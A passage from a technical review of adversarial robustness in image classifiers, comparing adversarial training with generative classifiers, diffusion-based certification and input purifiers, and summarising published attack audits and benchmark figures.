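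Four raters, including GPT-4, judged 727 of the attacked images invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two raters recognised the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%, and the estimate for people was 96.5%.

This undermines the usual assumption that the budget is too small to change what an image shows. It also counts in favour of adversarial training, because when an attack has to draw a recognisable deer to get the label "deer", the network's boundary is roughly where a person would put it. But the study had only three human raters, all from the research team, and the attacks targeted the network's weaknesses rather than the raters'. The agreement with human judgement may also be limited. *Adversarial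 robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 17 others from RobustBench, and argues that a robust classifier need not sort images as people do.

The CIFAR-10 record from 2024 had still not been beaten in April 2026. One attempt, MeanSparse, added a filtering step to the record network and seemed to raise its robust accuracy to 75.3%. According to RobustBench, a stronger attack then reduced this to 73.1%, slightly less than the network achieved without the filter.

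### Whether training only moves the boundary about

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured directly what a training step does to the boundary. They define an image's margin as its distance to the nearest point x̂ on the boundary. Let φ be the true class's score minus the highest other score, so that φ is zero on the boundary. If training changes the weights at a rate θ′, the margin grows at the speed

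s = ∇_θφ(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖

The numerator is the rate at which the true class's score rises relative to its rival's at x̂. The denominator is how steeply φ varies with the input there, so the same change in scores moves the boundary less where φ is steeper. A negative speed means the boundary is approaching the image, which makes the image easier to attack.

Two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks each received one step of adversarial training on one batch of images. The first had a clean accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 0% after ordinary training, and the second had 75% and 42% after adversarial training. Among images with a margin below 8/255, the step moved the decision boundary closer to 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though it was meant to protect those images.

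The critics are therefore partly right. But the boundary did not move closer to the other 71% or so of images, and over a full training run the gains clearly outweigh the losses, since robust accuracy rises from zero to more than 50%. A single step also cannot show whether the boundary repeatedly moves closer to the same images.

Xu and colleagues designed a training method, DyART, to reduce the conflict. It directly penalises each margin, with a penalty that falls exponentially with distance, so images near the boundary get priority. Among the most vulnerable images in the ordinarily trained network, this reduced the share that the boundary moved towards from 29.2% to 15.3%. After full training, however, robust accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 53.2% for standard adversarial training and 54.3% for TRADES. The conflict is therefore probably not the main obstacle to robustness, although they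 measured the reduction for only one step.

Training on attacks can also make the boundary more complicated without making it safer. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images that a CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify by an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening or removing the training attacks on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, and weakening them improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the network much less robust. They conclude that the network learns little that carries over to new images from full-strength attacks on images right beside the boundary, and that these attacks contribute to the loss of clean accuracy.

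This result is compatible with DyART's small gain from prioritising vulnerable images, because DyART also gives weight to images whose distance from the decision boundary is well over a tenth of the budget. It may also help to explain why GAIRAT, an earlier method that gives extra weight to images that need few attack steps to flip, had a robust accuracy of only 38.2% in Xu and colleagues' tests.

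Wang and colleagues used their finding to design a training method that applies weaker attacks to images beside the boundary. The method also trains the network to match its answer to a blend of two attacked versions of an image with the same blend of its answers to the unattacked versions. For a small network, clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. For a larger one, clean accuracy stayed at 87.5% and robust accuracy rose from 51.0% to 51.8%. These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost through adversarial training. Larger networks and more data appear to help much more, since the record network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy only about one point below that of the ordinary network in the table. However, the best ordinary classifiers now get almost every clean CIFAR-10 image right.

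### Attacks unlike those in training

Xu and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with several L∞ budgets. Standard adversarial training and TRADES used a budget of 8/255 in training, while DyART has no fixed budget. If adversarial training corrected the decision boundary only near the training attacks, robust accuracy should collapse just beyond the training budget.

| Method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
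|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 79.1% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 77.7% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 21.6% |
| DyART | 79.2% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 35.7% | 20.8% |

Robust accuracy falls steadily as perturbations grow, without a sudden drop at the training limit of 8/255, so the protection extends somewhat beyond that limit. It is still weak at twice the limit. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because people already misread some attacked images at 8/255.

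Adversarial training often protects poorly against attacks in norms other than the one used in training, for example on handwritten digits. But on ImageNet, the billion-weight network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* beat the previous records for L2 and L1 attacks by about 14 and 13 percentage points, although it had not trained on either kind. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein compared how well different architectures generalise to unseen kinds of attack, and concluded that the network's design matters too.

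None of these tests covers an attacker who can submit any input. Adversarial training does little to prepare a network for such an attacker, because even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined accept far more inputs than just natural images.

### A separate class for attacked inputs

Standard adversarial training labels an attacked image of a cat "cat", so a single boundary has to enclose both clean and attacked cats. In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2024) instead give each class's attacked images a separate class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 classes rather than ten. To classify an image, the network takes the higher of the two probabilities for each original class, so "attacked cat" still counts as "cat".

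They expect doubling the number of classes to make learning easier if each class then has a much simpler boundary. A standard bound from learning theory on the gap between training and test error grows with √((V + log k)/n), where V measures how complex the boundaries can be, k is the number of classes and n is the number of examples. With V = 1,000 and k = 10, halving V and doubling k lowers the bound by 29%. But the argument assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbations in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt them to the trained network.

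The table compares the method with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using networks of the same size, no extra training data and attackers with full knowledge of the defence.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under projected gradient descent | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.5% | 51.5% |
| Separate classes | 95.0% | 54.6% | 40.1% |

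Separate classes for attacked inputs preserve almost all of the clean accuracy, which was the main aim. They also match standard adversarial training against projected gradient descent, the attack used in training. But AutoAttack lowers their robust accuracy by another 14.5 points, compared with 3 points for standard adversarial training. Levi and Kontorovich attribute the larger drop to the attacked classes being tailored to projected gradient descent. Advocates of modelling legitimate data would expect such a failure, because the network has partly learned what a known attack looks like. The method did well against L2 and L1 attacks it was not trained on, but these also used projected gradient descent.

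Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. It is 50.3% if the attacker has the weights but ignores how the network combines each pair of classes, 47.8% if he knows that it combines them but has no access to the running system, and 40.1% if he has full access. Levi and Kontorovich consider the attacker with full access the least realistic, but by the white-box standard that Carlini and colleagues recommend, 40.1% is the figure that matters. It too may be an overestimate, because AutoAttack is a general test not designed for paired classes.

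Increasing the weight of the attacked classes in training makes the network more robust. At eight times the normal weight, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.9%, 5.6 points lower than with standard adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 92.6%, 7.5 points higher. Levi and Kontorovich found that TRADES could not reach such high clean accuracy without losing almost all its robustness. The method may therefore suit systems that rarely face attacks, but it is a poor choice where attacks are the main concern.

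### The record under independent attack

Adversarially trained classifiers have kept most of their measured robust accuracy under stronger attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with projected gradient descent, robust accuracy was 47.0% for the original method and 56.6% for TRADES. RobustBench now lists 44.0% and 53.1%. Other approaches have done much worse. Three defences on the leaderboard, which restrict a network's hidden features, regularise its gradients or cluster its training data, have robust accuracies between 0% and 0.3%. A fourth, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, has 7.4%.

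A classifier trained on attacks can still have an unreliable robustness score. One variant, Customized Adversarial Training, adjusts the perturbation size and the label for each training image. In Levi and Kontorovich's comparison, its robust accuracy was 73.4% under projected gradient descent but 34.8% under AutoAttack. They cite later work that attributes the difference to gradient masking.

The leaderboard also cannot compare the two strategies fairly, because RobustBench restricts which models it considers in order to keep its standard test reliable. A purifier that adds random noise, or a detector that may reject an input, doesn't fit a test designed for ordinary classifiers with usable gradients. Adversarial training's dominance in the rankings therefore shows that it is the best-tested way to make such classifiers robust, but the rankings cannot show how a good model of the data would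 compare.

Defenders can also say that the method's remaining failures are measured, so a user can plan for them. The failure rate is still high for security purposes. If the record CIFAR-10 classifier resists attack on 73.7% of images, an attacker who picks ten at random has about a 95% chance of succeeding on at least one.

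## Attack tests of classifiers that model each class

A generative classifier usually trains only on legitimate data, so if the argument for modelling that data is right, it should resist attacks in every norm. Adversarial training, by contrast, protects best in the norm used for training. Researchers have tested this prediction with autoencoders since 2018 and with diffusion models since 2023. The results are promising for handwritten digits and mixed for photographs, and one well-known generative classifier failed almost completely when outsiders attacked it.

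### One autoencoder per digit

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduces analysis by synthesis, a model made of ten variational autoencoders, each trained on one handwritten digit. Each decoder turns a code of eight numbers into an image of its digit. The model classifies an image as the digit whose decoder can reproduce it best.

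1. For each digit, decode 8,000 random codes and keep the one with the highest score.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Choose the digit whose best code has the highest score.

The score for digit c is

ℓ_c(x) = max_z [ −‖x − G_c(z)‖² / 2σ² − ‖z‖² / 2 ] + constant

Here G_c(z) is the image that the decoder for c makes from the code z, and σ sets the weight of reconstruction errors. The second term penalises unusual codes. The score approximates the lower bound on log p(x|c) that autoencoders maximise in training. An encoder would find a code much faster, but it is a neural network that an attacker could fool, so Schott and colleagues use the encoders only in training.

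They turn the scores into probabilities with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

p(c|x) = (exp(αℓ_c) + η) / Σₖ (exp(αℓₖ) + η)

The factor α rescales the scores, and η is a small constant that keeps the model from being confident about inputs that are unlikely under every class. In the one-dimensional example, Bayes' rule gave an input at −6 a probability near 1 of being legitimate. Adding 0.0001 to both densities makes the odds there almost exactly even, while the classifier remains 99.9% confident at 0. The constant never changes which class scores highest, so it helps only if the system rejects low-confidence inputs.

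To test how confident classifiers are on images far from the data, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a classifier gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. An ordinary network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues both reached this level on unrecognisable images. Analysis by synthesis did not give such confident answers far from the data. Adding η to an ordinary network's formula did not help, presumably because the network's scores do not measure how well a class explains the image.

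### A guarantee from reconstruction distances

The score changes smoothly with the image, which gives a guarantee against L2 attacks. Let r be the distance between an image x and its reconstruction by the correct decoder, and d the distance from x to the nearest image that any other decoder can produce. Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance ε.

1. The correct decoder can still use the old code z, so its reconstruction is at most r + ε from the attacked image.
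2. Every image from a wrong decoder is still at least d − ε away.
3. The correct digit therefore keeps the highest score as long as (r + ε)² + σ²‖z‖² < (d − ε)².
4. Solving for ε gives

ε < (d − r)/2 − σ²‖z‖² / 2(d + r)

If the correct decoder comes within a distance of 2 of the image and no other decoder comes closer than 4, an attack must have a size of at least about 1 to succeed, apart from a small correction for the code. This minimum is half the gap between the two distances, for the same reason as with an ideal purifier.

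The average guarantee on the MNIST test images was 0.69. An earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko guaranteed 0.48 at about the same clean accuracy. But the calculation assumes that the search finds the nearest image a wrong decoder can produce. If the search misses a nearer one, d and the guarantee are both too large. Schott and colleagues consider their estimates very tight, since the search covers only eight dimensions and starts from thousands of points.

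### Results on MNIST

The tests used every applicable attack on six classifiers and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The table gives the median size of that change, followed in brackets by robust accuracy with changes limited to 1.5 for L2, 0.3 for L∞ and 12 pixels for L0. Two of the classifiers round every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
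|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 (8%) | 0.08 (0%) | 9 (19%) |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 0.9 (3%) | 0.34 (64%) | 11 (38%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 (53%) | 0.19 (22%) | 10 (34%) |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 (35%) | 0.34 (88%) | 4 (0%) |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 (80%) | 0.23 (8%) | 22 (78%) |
| Analysis by synthesis with rounding | 99.0% | 1.3 (39%) | 0.44 (77%) | 36 (82%) |

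Analysis by synthesis is clearly more robust than adversarial training against L2 and L0 attacks. However, the adversarial training used L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, so only the L∞ column tests that network against the kind of attack it was trained on. Its robust accuracy there was 88%, compared with 8% for plain analysis by synthesis.

A model of the data can also be more robust under one norm than under others. The score uses squared L2 distance to measure reconstruction error, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 is an L2 change of 8.4, far more than the model's median of 2.3. A different error measure would probably have given a different pattern of strengths.

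Rounding raises the model's L∞ accuracy from 8% to 77%, but it also raises an ordinary network's from 0% to 64%. Most of the L∞ robustness therefore comes from MNIST pixels being nearly all black or white. Rounding also lowers the model's median L2 distance from 2.3 to 1.3, probably because a tiny change can now flip a grey pixel at the edge of a stroke to black or white. Schott and colleagues add that with an L∞ budget of 0.35 instead of 0.3, the rounded version would have beaten adversarial training by a wide margin.

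The comparison is fair only if the attacks were equally strong. The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, reduced the adversarially trained network's median L2 distance to 1.4, although Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 5. Analysis by synthesis is harder to attack because its search over codes prevents an attacker from computing gradients directly. Schott and colleagues concede that this may give it an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically and also designed an attack specifically for the model. This attack repeatedly moves the image a hundredth of the way towards the best reconstruction by a wrong decoder. On its own, it gave a median distance of 2.7, so it was no stronger than the general attacks.

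The successful attacks suggest that the model has learned something about digits, because many of the attacked images look like a mixture of the original digit and the one the model predicted. The changes that fool the adversarially trained network are also visible, but they make little sense to people.

A model can score as very robust because it fails to respond to real changes in an image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues cite evidence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that changing 25 pixels of an MNIST image can make people read a different digit. The rounded model's median is 36 pixels, so for more than half of the digits no attack succeeded with 25 or fewer. If an attacker turns a 3 into an 8 and the model still classifies it as a 3, the model is wrong, but an ordinary attack test counts the classification as correct. The L0 figures may therefore partly measure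 the model's failure to detect that the digit has changed.

A first version for CIFAR-10 photographs classified only 54% of clean images correctly. The method is also slow because, with ten classes, it must decode 80,000 codes for each image before the gradient steps begin, and each added class increases that number.

### Deep Bayes

The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues, which they named deep Bayes, need only ten random codes per class. All classes share the same networks, and the encoder takes the class as an additional input. Li and colleagues compared several ways of connecting the image x, the class y and the code z. The most robust one assumes that the code produces both the image and the label:

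p(x, y, z) = p(z) · p(y|z) · p(x|z)

They reported that generative versions were generally more robust than discriminative ones of similar design. But the discriminative networks were not adversarially trained, so the comparison does not show which strategy is better. On MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3, the most robust version was 31% accurate under projected gradient descent and 5% accurate under a variant with momentum, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network in Schott and colleagues' tests.

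The first test on photographs used an easier task, telling aeroplanes from frogs. The best classifier kept 66% accuracy under projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.1. Classifying all ten CIFAR-10 classes with about 90% clean accuracy required modelling the internal features of VGG16, an ordinary discriminative network, instead of the pixels.

They also checked for gradient masking. Attacks transferred from substitute networks and attacks using numerically estimated gradients both did worse than attacks using exact gradients, so they concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. An attack designed to defeat both the classifier and the detector could lower the detection rate only by fooling the classifier less often.

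### The 2020 audit

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. Designers had already tried adaptive attacks on nearly all of them, compared with only about a third of new defences in 2018. The team's new attacks still reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what its designers had claimed, and the designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked.

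For each defence, the auditors read the paper and the code, guessed which part did the real work, and attacked that part with the simplest suitable loss. Deep Bayes was a good candidate because it is so complicated. It scores each class k by combining four terms:

score = −(image reconstruction error) − (label loss) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, k)

The label loss measures how badly the second decoder recovers the class k from the code, which the encoder draws from the distribution q. The classifier averages over ten random codes, and a detector then rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities.

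The original results already contained a warning sign, because attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.5 on MNIST had not reduced accuracy to zero, even though that budget lets an attacker turn any digit into a uniformly grey image. The auditors also found that the MNIST classifier had a 5–10% chance of misclassifying an unchanged image on each attempt. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same image 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

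The auditors found that only one of the four terms, the label loss, differed much between classes. They ran projected gradient descent on that term alone, averaging over 100 codes instead of ten to reduce the randomness. The attack reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the auditors had not yet tried to evade it.

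The attack that also defeated the detector changed an image until the model's internal values matched those for a natural image of another class, so everything the detector computed from those values looked normal. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1%. A simpler attack, which only matched the VGG16 features, succeeded every time.

The version of the model that the auditors attacked was generative in form, but it classified mostly by predicting a label from a code, as a discriminative network does. Its image decoder did not receive the class, so the class could affect the reconstruction only through the encoder's choice of code, whereas it entered the label loss directly. On CIFAR-10, even the data it modelled were features from a discriminative network. The detector that the auditors defeated doesn't need a generative model either, as Li and colleagues note, because it uses only the class probabilities.

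The result is therefore weak evidence about a classifier that actually relies on its data model. Analysis by synthesis has a separate decoder for each digit, so its answer depends entirely on how well each class explains the image. The auditors do not claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences "hold no merit whatsoever", and they allow that other versions might improve robustness. But they put the burden on the defender to show this with strong adaptive attacks.

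Most of the other defences in the audit relied on ensembles of networks, new loss functions, unusual activation functions or changes to the input, rather than on generative classifiers. One detector assumed that random noise would alter the class scores of attacked images more than those of clean ones. Standard attacks tend to produce images either unusually close to the decision boundary or unusually far from it, which makes them easy to detect. The auditors instead made attacked images match the class scores of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced the defence's accuracy to 17%, and to 0% once they also averaged over the noise.

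They also warn against relying on automated tests. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, had been tried on four of the same defences and only partly broke two that the audit broke completely.

### Classifying by removing noise

Diffusion models offer a much better model of photographs than the autoencoders of 2018. To classify an image x, a defender compares how well such a model predicts added noise when given each class label y. The average error is

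e(x, y) = E[ wₜ · ‖noise − prediction(xₜ, t, y)‖² ]

where xₜ is x with noise added at level t, wₜ is a weight for that level, and E averages over levels and random noise. The classifier picks the class with the lowest error. This follows from Bayes' rule, because −e(x, y) is, up to a constant, a lower bound on log p(x|y). The probabilities are

p(y|x) = exp(−e(x, y)) / Σₖ exp(−e(x, k))

The formula is exact only if the bound is equally loose for every class, which nobody can check directly.

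*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) first tests a diffusion classifier that uses the best possible noise predictor. For a finite set of images, this predictor has a simple formula, which in effect compares the input image x with a weighted average of the known images of each class. The classifier had 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its known images included the test images. An L∞ change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 1.7 in L2 distance, so the attacked image usually remains close to its original, which has the right label. The result shows that the formula works when the model has memorised the test images and their labels, but not that a better diffusion model would be equally robust on new images.

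The trained model did much worse, with a robust accuracy of 35.9% at 8/255. Chen and colleagues found that its denoising errors on attacked images were far larger than those of the ideal model, so either the model's density was inaccurate for those images or the bound was loose. They therefore added a step before classification that moves each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the image more likely under the model, regardless of its class. They call the combination the robust diffusion classifier.

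The table compares these classifiers with adversarially trained networks on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column gives results for an attack that shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing their colours.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
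| Earlier score-based generative classifier | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the robust diffusion classifier does well in every column, while each adversarially trained network does best against the kind of attack it was trained on. Under L2 attacks, the diffusion classifier beats the network trained on L∞ attacks by 12 percentage points, and under L∞ attacks it beats the network trained on L2 attacks by 22. Advocates of modelling legitimate data predict this pattern. Compared at equal budgets with a network trained for the same norm, the diffusion classifier is 4.8 points ahead in L∞ and 2.7 points behind in L2.

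Each of these figures comes from 512 images, so its margin of error is three to four points. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network has since reached 73.7% on the full test set at the same L∞ budget, which leaves a lead of only two points.

The added step also contributed more to the L∞ result than the diffusion classifier did. The step gave 71.7% in front of an ordinary discriminative network, while the diffusion classifier gave 35.9% without the step. Because the step is a form of purification, the 35.9% figure is the better measure of whether modelling each class makes a classifier robust. Adversarial training does far better than that in L∞.

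### How strong the attacks on diffusion classifiers were

AutoAttack can attack the plain diffusion classifier directly. The robust version is harder to attack because differentiating through the added step requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues therefore computed gradients as if the step left the image unchanged, and used AutoAttack for the rest of the attack.

They tested this shortcut on a version that makes one adjustment to the image instead of five. Exact gradients lowered its robust accuracy to 69.5%, and the shortcut lowered it to 69.9%. Both figures are slightly below the adversarially trained network's 70.9%. Only the version with five adjustments beats that network, and exact gradients required too much computation to use on it. The shortcut quite possibly becomes less accurate as the number of adjustments grows.

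Two other checks support the result. One attack also tried to keep the image likely under the diffusion model, so that the added step would have nothing to correct. It did no better, with robust accuracy at 77.5%. The gradients were consistent across random draws, with an average cosine similarity of about 98%, so randomness probably did not prevent the attacker from finding the right direction.

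The results for small shifts are more suspect. The diffusion classifier was exactly as accurate with the attack as without it, so the attack does not seem to have fooled it on any image. The robust version got about two more of the 512 images wrong under attack. But the same attack fooled both adversarially trained networks almost every time. Either denoising makes a classifier extremely insensitive to such shifts, or the attack did not work properly on the two diffusion classifiers. Testing larger shifts would help to show which explanation is right, because a working attack must eventually reduce accuracy as the shifts grow.

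Adversarial training can also partly protect against this threat. In the same tests, a network trained on attacks limited by a measure of visual similarity kept 39.7% accuracy under small shifts. However, the network was much smaller, and its clean accuracy was only 75.6%.

The earlier score-based classifier in the table uses a model closely related to the diffusion classifier's, but it computes the likelihood of each class by integration instead of averaging denoising errors, and it had no robustness. Two other classifiers that model the data also did badly under L∞ attacks, with 0% and 8.2%. Modelling the data is therefore not enough for robustness. The diffusion classifier may do better because the added noise masks small perturbations before the network makes its predictions. Using fewer noise levels hardly changed its clean accuracy but made it much less robust. This fits the explanation,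 although Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to a poorer estimate of the likelihood.

All these figures come from the defence's designers. Their evaluation is more thorough than most, but the designers of deep Bayes had also tried adaptive attacks and checked for gradient masking.

### Certified robustness

A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem, because no later attack can overturn it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change only gradually with the input. This is because the probabilities are calculated from denoising errors averaged over Gaussian noise. A small change to the input shifts the noisy images very little compared with the spread of the noise, so the averages cannot change abruptly.

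If each class's probability can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of L2 distance, a class with a large lead is certain to stay ahead within some radius of the original input. This guaranteed radius can never exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156. The attack tests suggest that the classifier is considerably more robust than this. The bound is loose because it assumes that the probabilities change at the maximum rate along the attacker's whole path.

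To get larger radii, Chen and colleagues used randomised smoothing, a general method that works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no L2 change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the answer. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.64. Since the true shares are unknown, the defender estimates them from a sample and uses cautious bounds, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

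Smoothing needs a classifier that works on noisy images, but an ordinary diffusion classifier expects clean ones. Chen and colleagues derived a lower bound on the likelihood of an image that already contains noise. In their better version, the model first denoises the image without using a label. It then adds more noise and denoises the result once for each class. The classifier chooses the class whose predictions agree best with the prediction made without a label.

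| | Clean accuracy | L2 radius 0.25 | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noised diffusion classifier | 91.2% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| Previous best without extra data | 87.6% | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% |

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that the diffusion classifier provably gets right for every change within the radius. These figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so comparing them directly favours the attacked network. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the diffusion classifier is guaranteed 70.7% and the network adversarially trained for L2 scored 84.8% under attack, so either could be more robust. The network trained on L∞ attacks scored 69.7%, roughly equal to the guarantee, so the diffusion classifier is probably at least as robust as that network in L2.

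The guarantees do not cover the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.75 covers every L∞ change only up to about 3.4/255. Standard adversarial training had 71.2% robust accuracy at 4/255 in tests by Xu and colleagues, but that figure was measured under attack, not proven.

The guarantee also comes only partly from the model of the data, since smoothing would give some guarantee to any classifier that tolerates noise. The previous best method already used a diffusion model, but only to clean up the noisy copies before a discriminative network classified them. The gain of four to six points over that method is a better estimate of what the diffusion model adds by classifying the copies itself.

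### The cost per image and autoregressive models

A basic diffusion classifier runs its network once for every combination of class and noise level. With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, it needs 10,000 runs per image. Chen and colleagues changed the network's last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once, which divides the number of runs by the number of classes. For the certified version, they reused the same noisy samples for all classes and eliminated unlikely classes early, which cut computation by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet.

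Running the classifier takes a lot of computation, which limits how thoroughly it can be tested. Every step of an attack has to run it, so the attack tests covered only 512 images. Attackers need the same computation, but a determined attacker may be willing to use more on one image than a researcher can use on thousands.

Autoregressive image models are an alternative that needs less computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses a model that represents an image as 680 tokens, ordered from a coarse version of the whole picture to a fine one. The likelihood is a product of the model's predictions for these tokens, so one run per class is enough to compute it. The coarse tokens can usually rule out most classes, so the classifier uses them to narrow 100 classes down to ten. It then uses all 680 tokens to cut these to three, and a more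 careful estimate to choose among the three.

The table compares accuracy and computation on 100 ImageNet classes, as reported in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*. One gigaflop is a billion arithmetic operations.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gigaflops per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 415,056 |
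| Autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 4,649 |

The autoregressive classifier needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier and is only one point less accurate. It still needs over 1,100 times as much computation as a ResNet that is more accurate than both.

This comparison did not test the classifiers against attacks, so it is no evidence of adversarial robustness. It did find that adding a little noise to an image's internal features changed 69% of its tokens and noticeably changed the likelihoods, although the reconstructed picture looked almost identical. Averaging the likelihood over ten noisy versions raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3% before any other improvement, so the instability was already causing errors without an attacker. An attacker could exploit this instability by searching for the changes that disturb the tokens most.

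Larger autoregressive models were also worse classifiers. Across four models of increasing size, the generated images became steadily more realistic, but accuracy fell from 83.3% for the smallest model to 65.0% for the largest. A large model can predict the finer tokens well from the coarser ones even when the label is wrong, so the label affects the likelihood less. Fetaya and colleagues found the same problem in flow models.

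Further training, which rewarded high likelihood under the right label and penalised it under a wrong one, raised accuracy to 88.7% for the smallest model but only 71.6% for the largest. This training also slightly lowered accuracy on sketches and on a set of difficult photographs. Better image generators therefore won't necessarily make better generative classifiers, let alone more robust ones.

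## Attack tests of defences that move inputs back towards the data

A model of the data can also protect an existing classifier by purifying its inputs. The purifier usually trains on legitimate data alone, so its builder doesn't have to predict the attacks, and one purifier can serve many classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a perfect purifier would provide some protection. Real purifiers have done poorly under attack, though the most recent have done better than the first.

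### The first purifiers

MagNet (2017), by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, passes each image through an autoencoder trained only on clean images, so it should reproduce the image without the perturbation. Defense-GAN (2018) uses an image generator trained to fool a second network, which was trained to tell generated images from real ones. Defense-GAN searches for the generator's closest match to the input and classifies that match instead. This is a practical version of Fawzi and colleagues' ideal purifier, with an imperfect generator and an approximate search. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, adjusts an image's pixels within a small range to make the image more likely under a PixelCNN.

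An attacker can calculate gradients directly through an autoencoder like MagNet's. Athalye and colleagues note that this often defeats a smooth purifier. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend are harder to attack because they run long loops of small adjustments, and gradients through such loops tend to vanish or explode. Attacks that needed those gradients failed, which made the defences look robust.

The 2018 re-evaluation avoided the loop by exploiting the fact that a good purifier g should leave clean images almost unchanged. This means g(x) ≈ x, so the slope of g is roughly 1. The attack repeats three steps.

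1. Run the real purifier on the current attacked image x̂ to get g(x̂).
2. Calculate the classifier's gradient at g(x̂).
3. Move x̂ itself in that direction, as if the purifier were not there.

Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives a gradient-based attack no direction. But raising a pixel by 0.1 still raises the output by 0.1, so the attacker can use a slope of 1 in place of the exact gradient. This approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. The attacker must still run the real purifier in the forward pass, which computes the model's output. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation there too, their attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

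An ordinary network with PixelDefend in front of it classified 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the attack reduced this to 9% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, although Athalye and colleagues reported 0% accuracy for its underlying principle. An attacker can search the generator's own images for ones the network misclassifies, and a perfect purifier would leave those images unchanged. This attack failed in practice only because the real purifier is imperfect, so the 55% is little evidence that modelling the data works as a defence.

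### The fragile classifier behind the purifier

Critics of purification object that it leaves the classifier as fragile as before. Almost every image still has misclassified images very close to it, and the attacker only has to find an input that the purifier turns into one of them.

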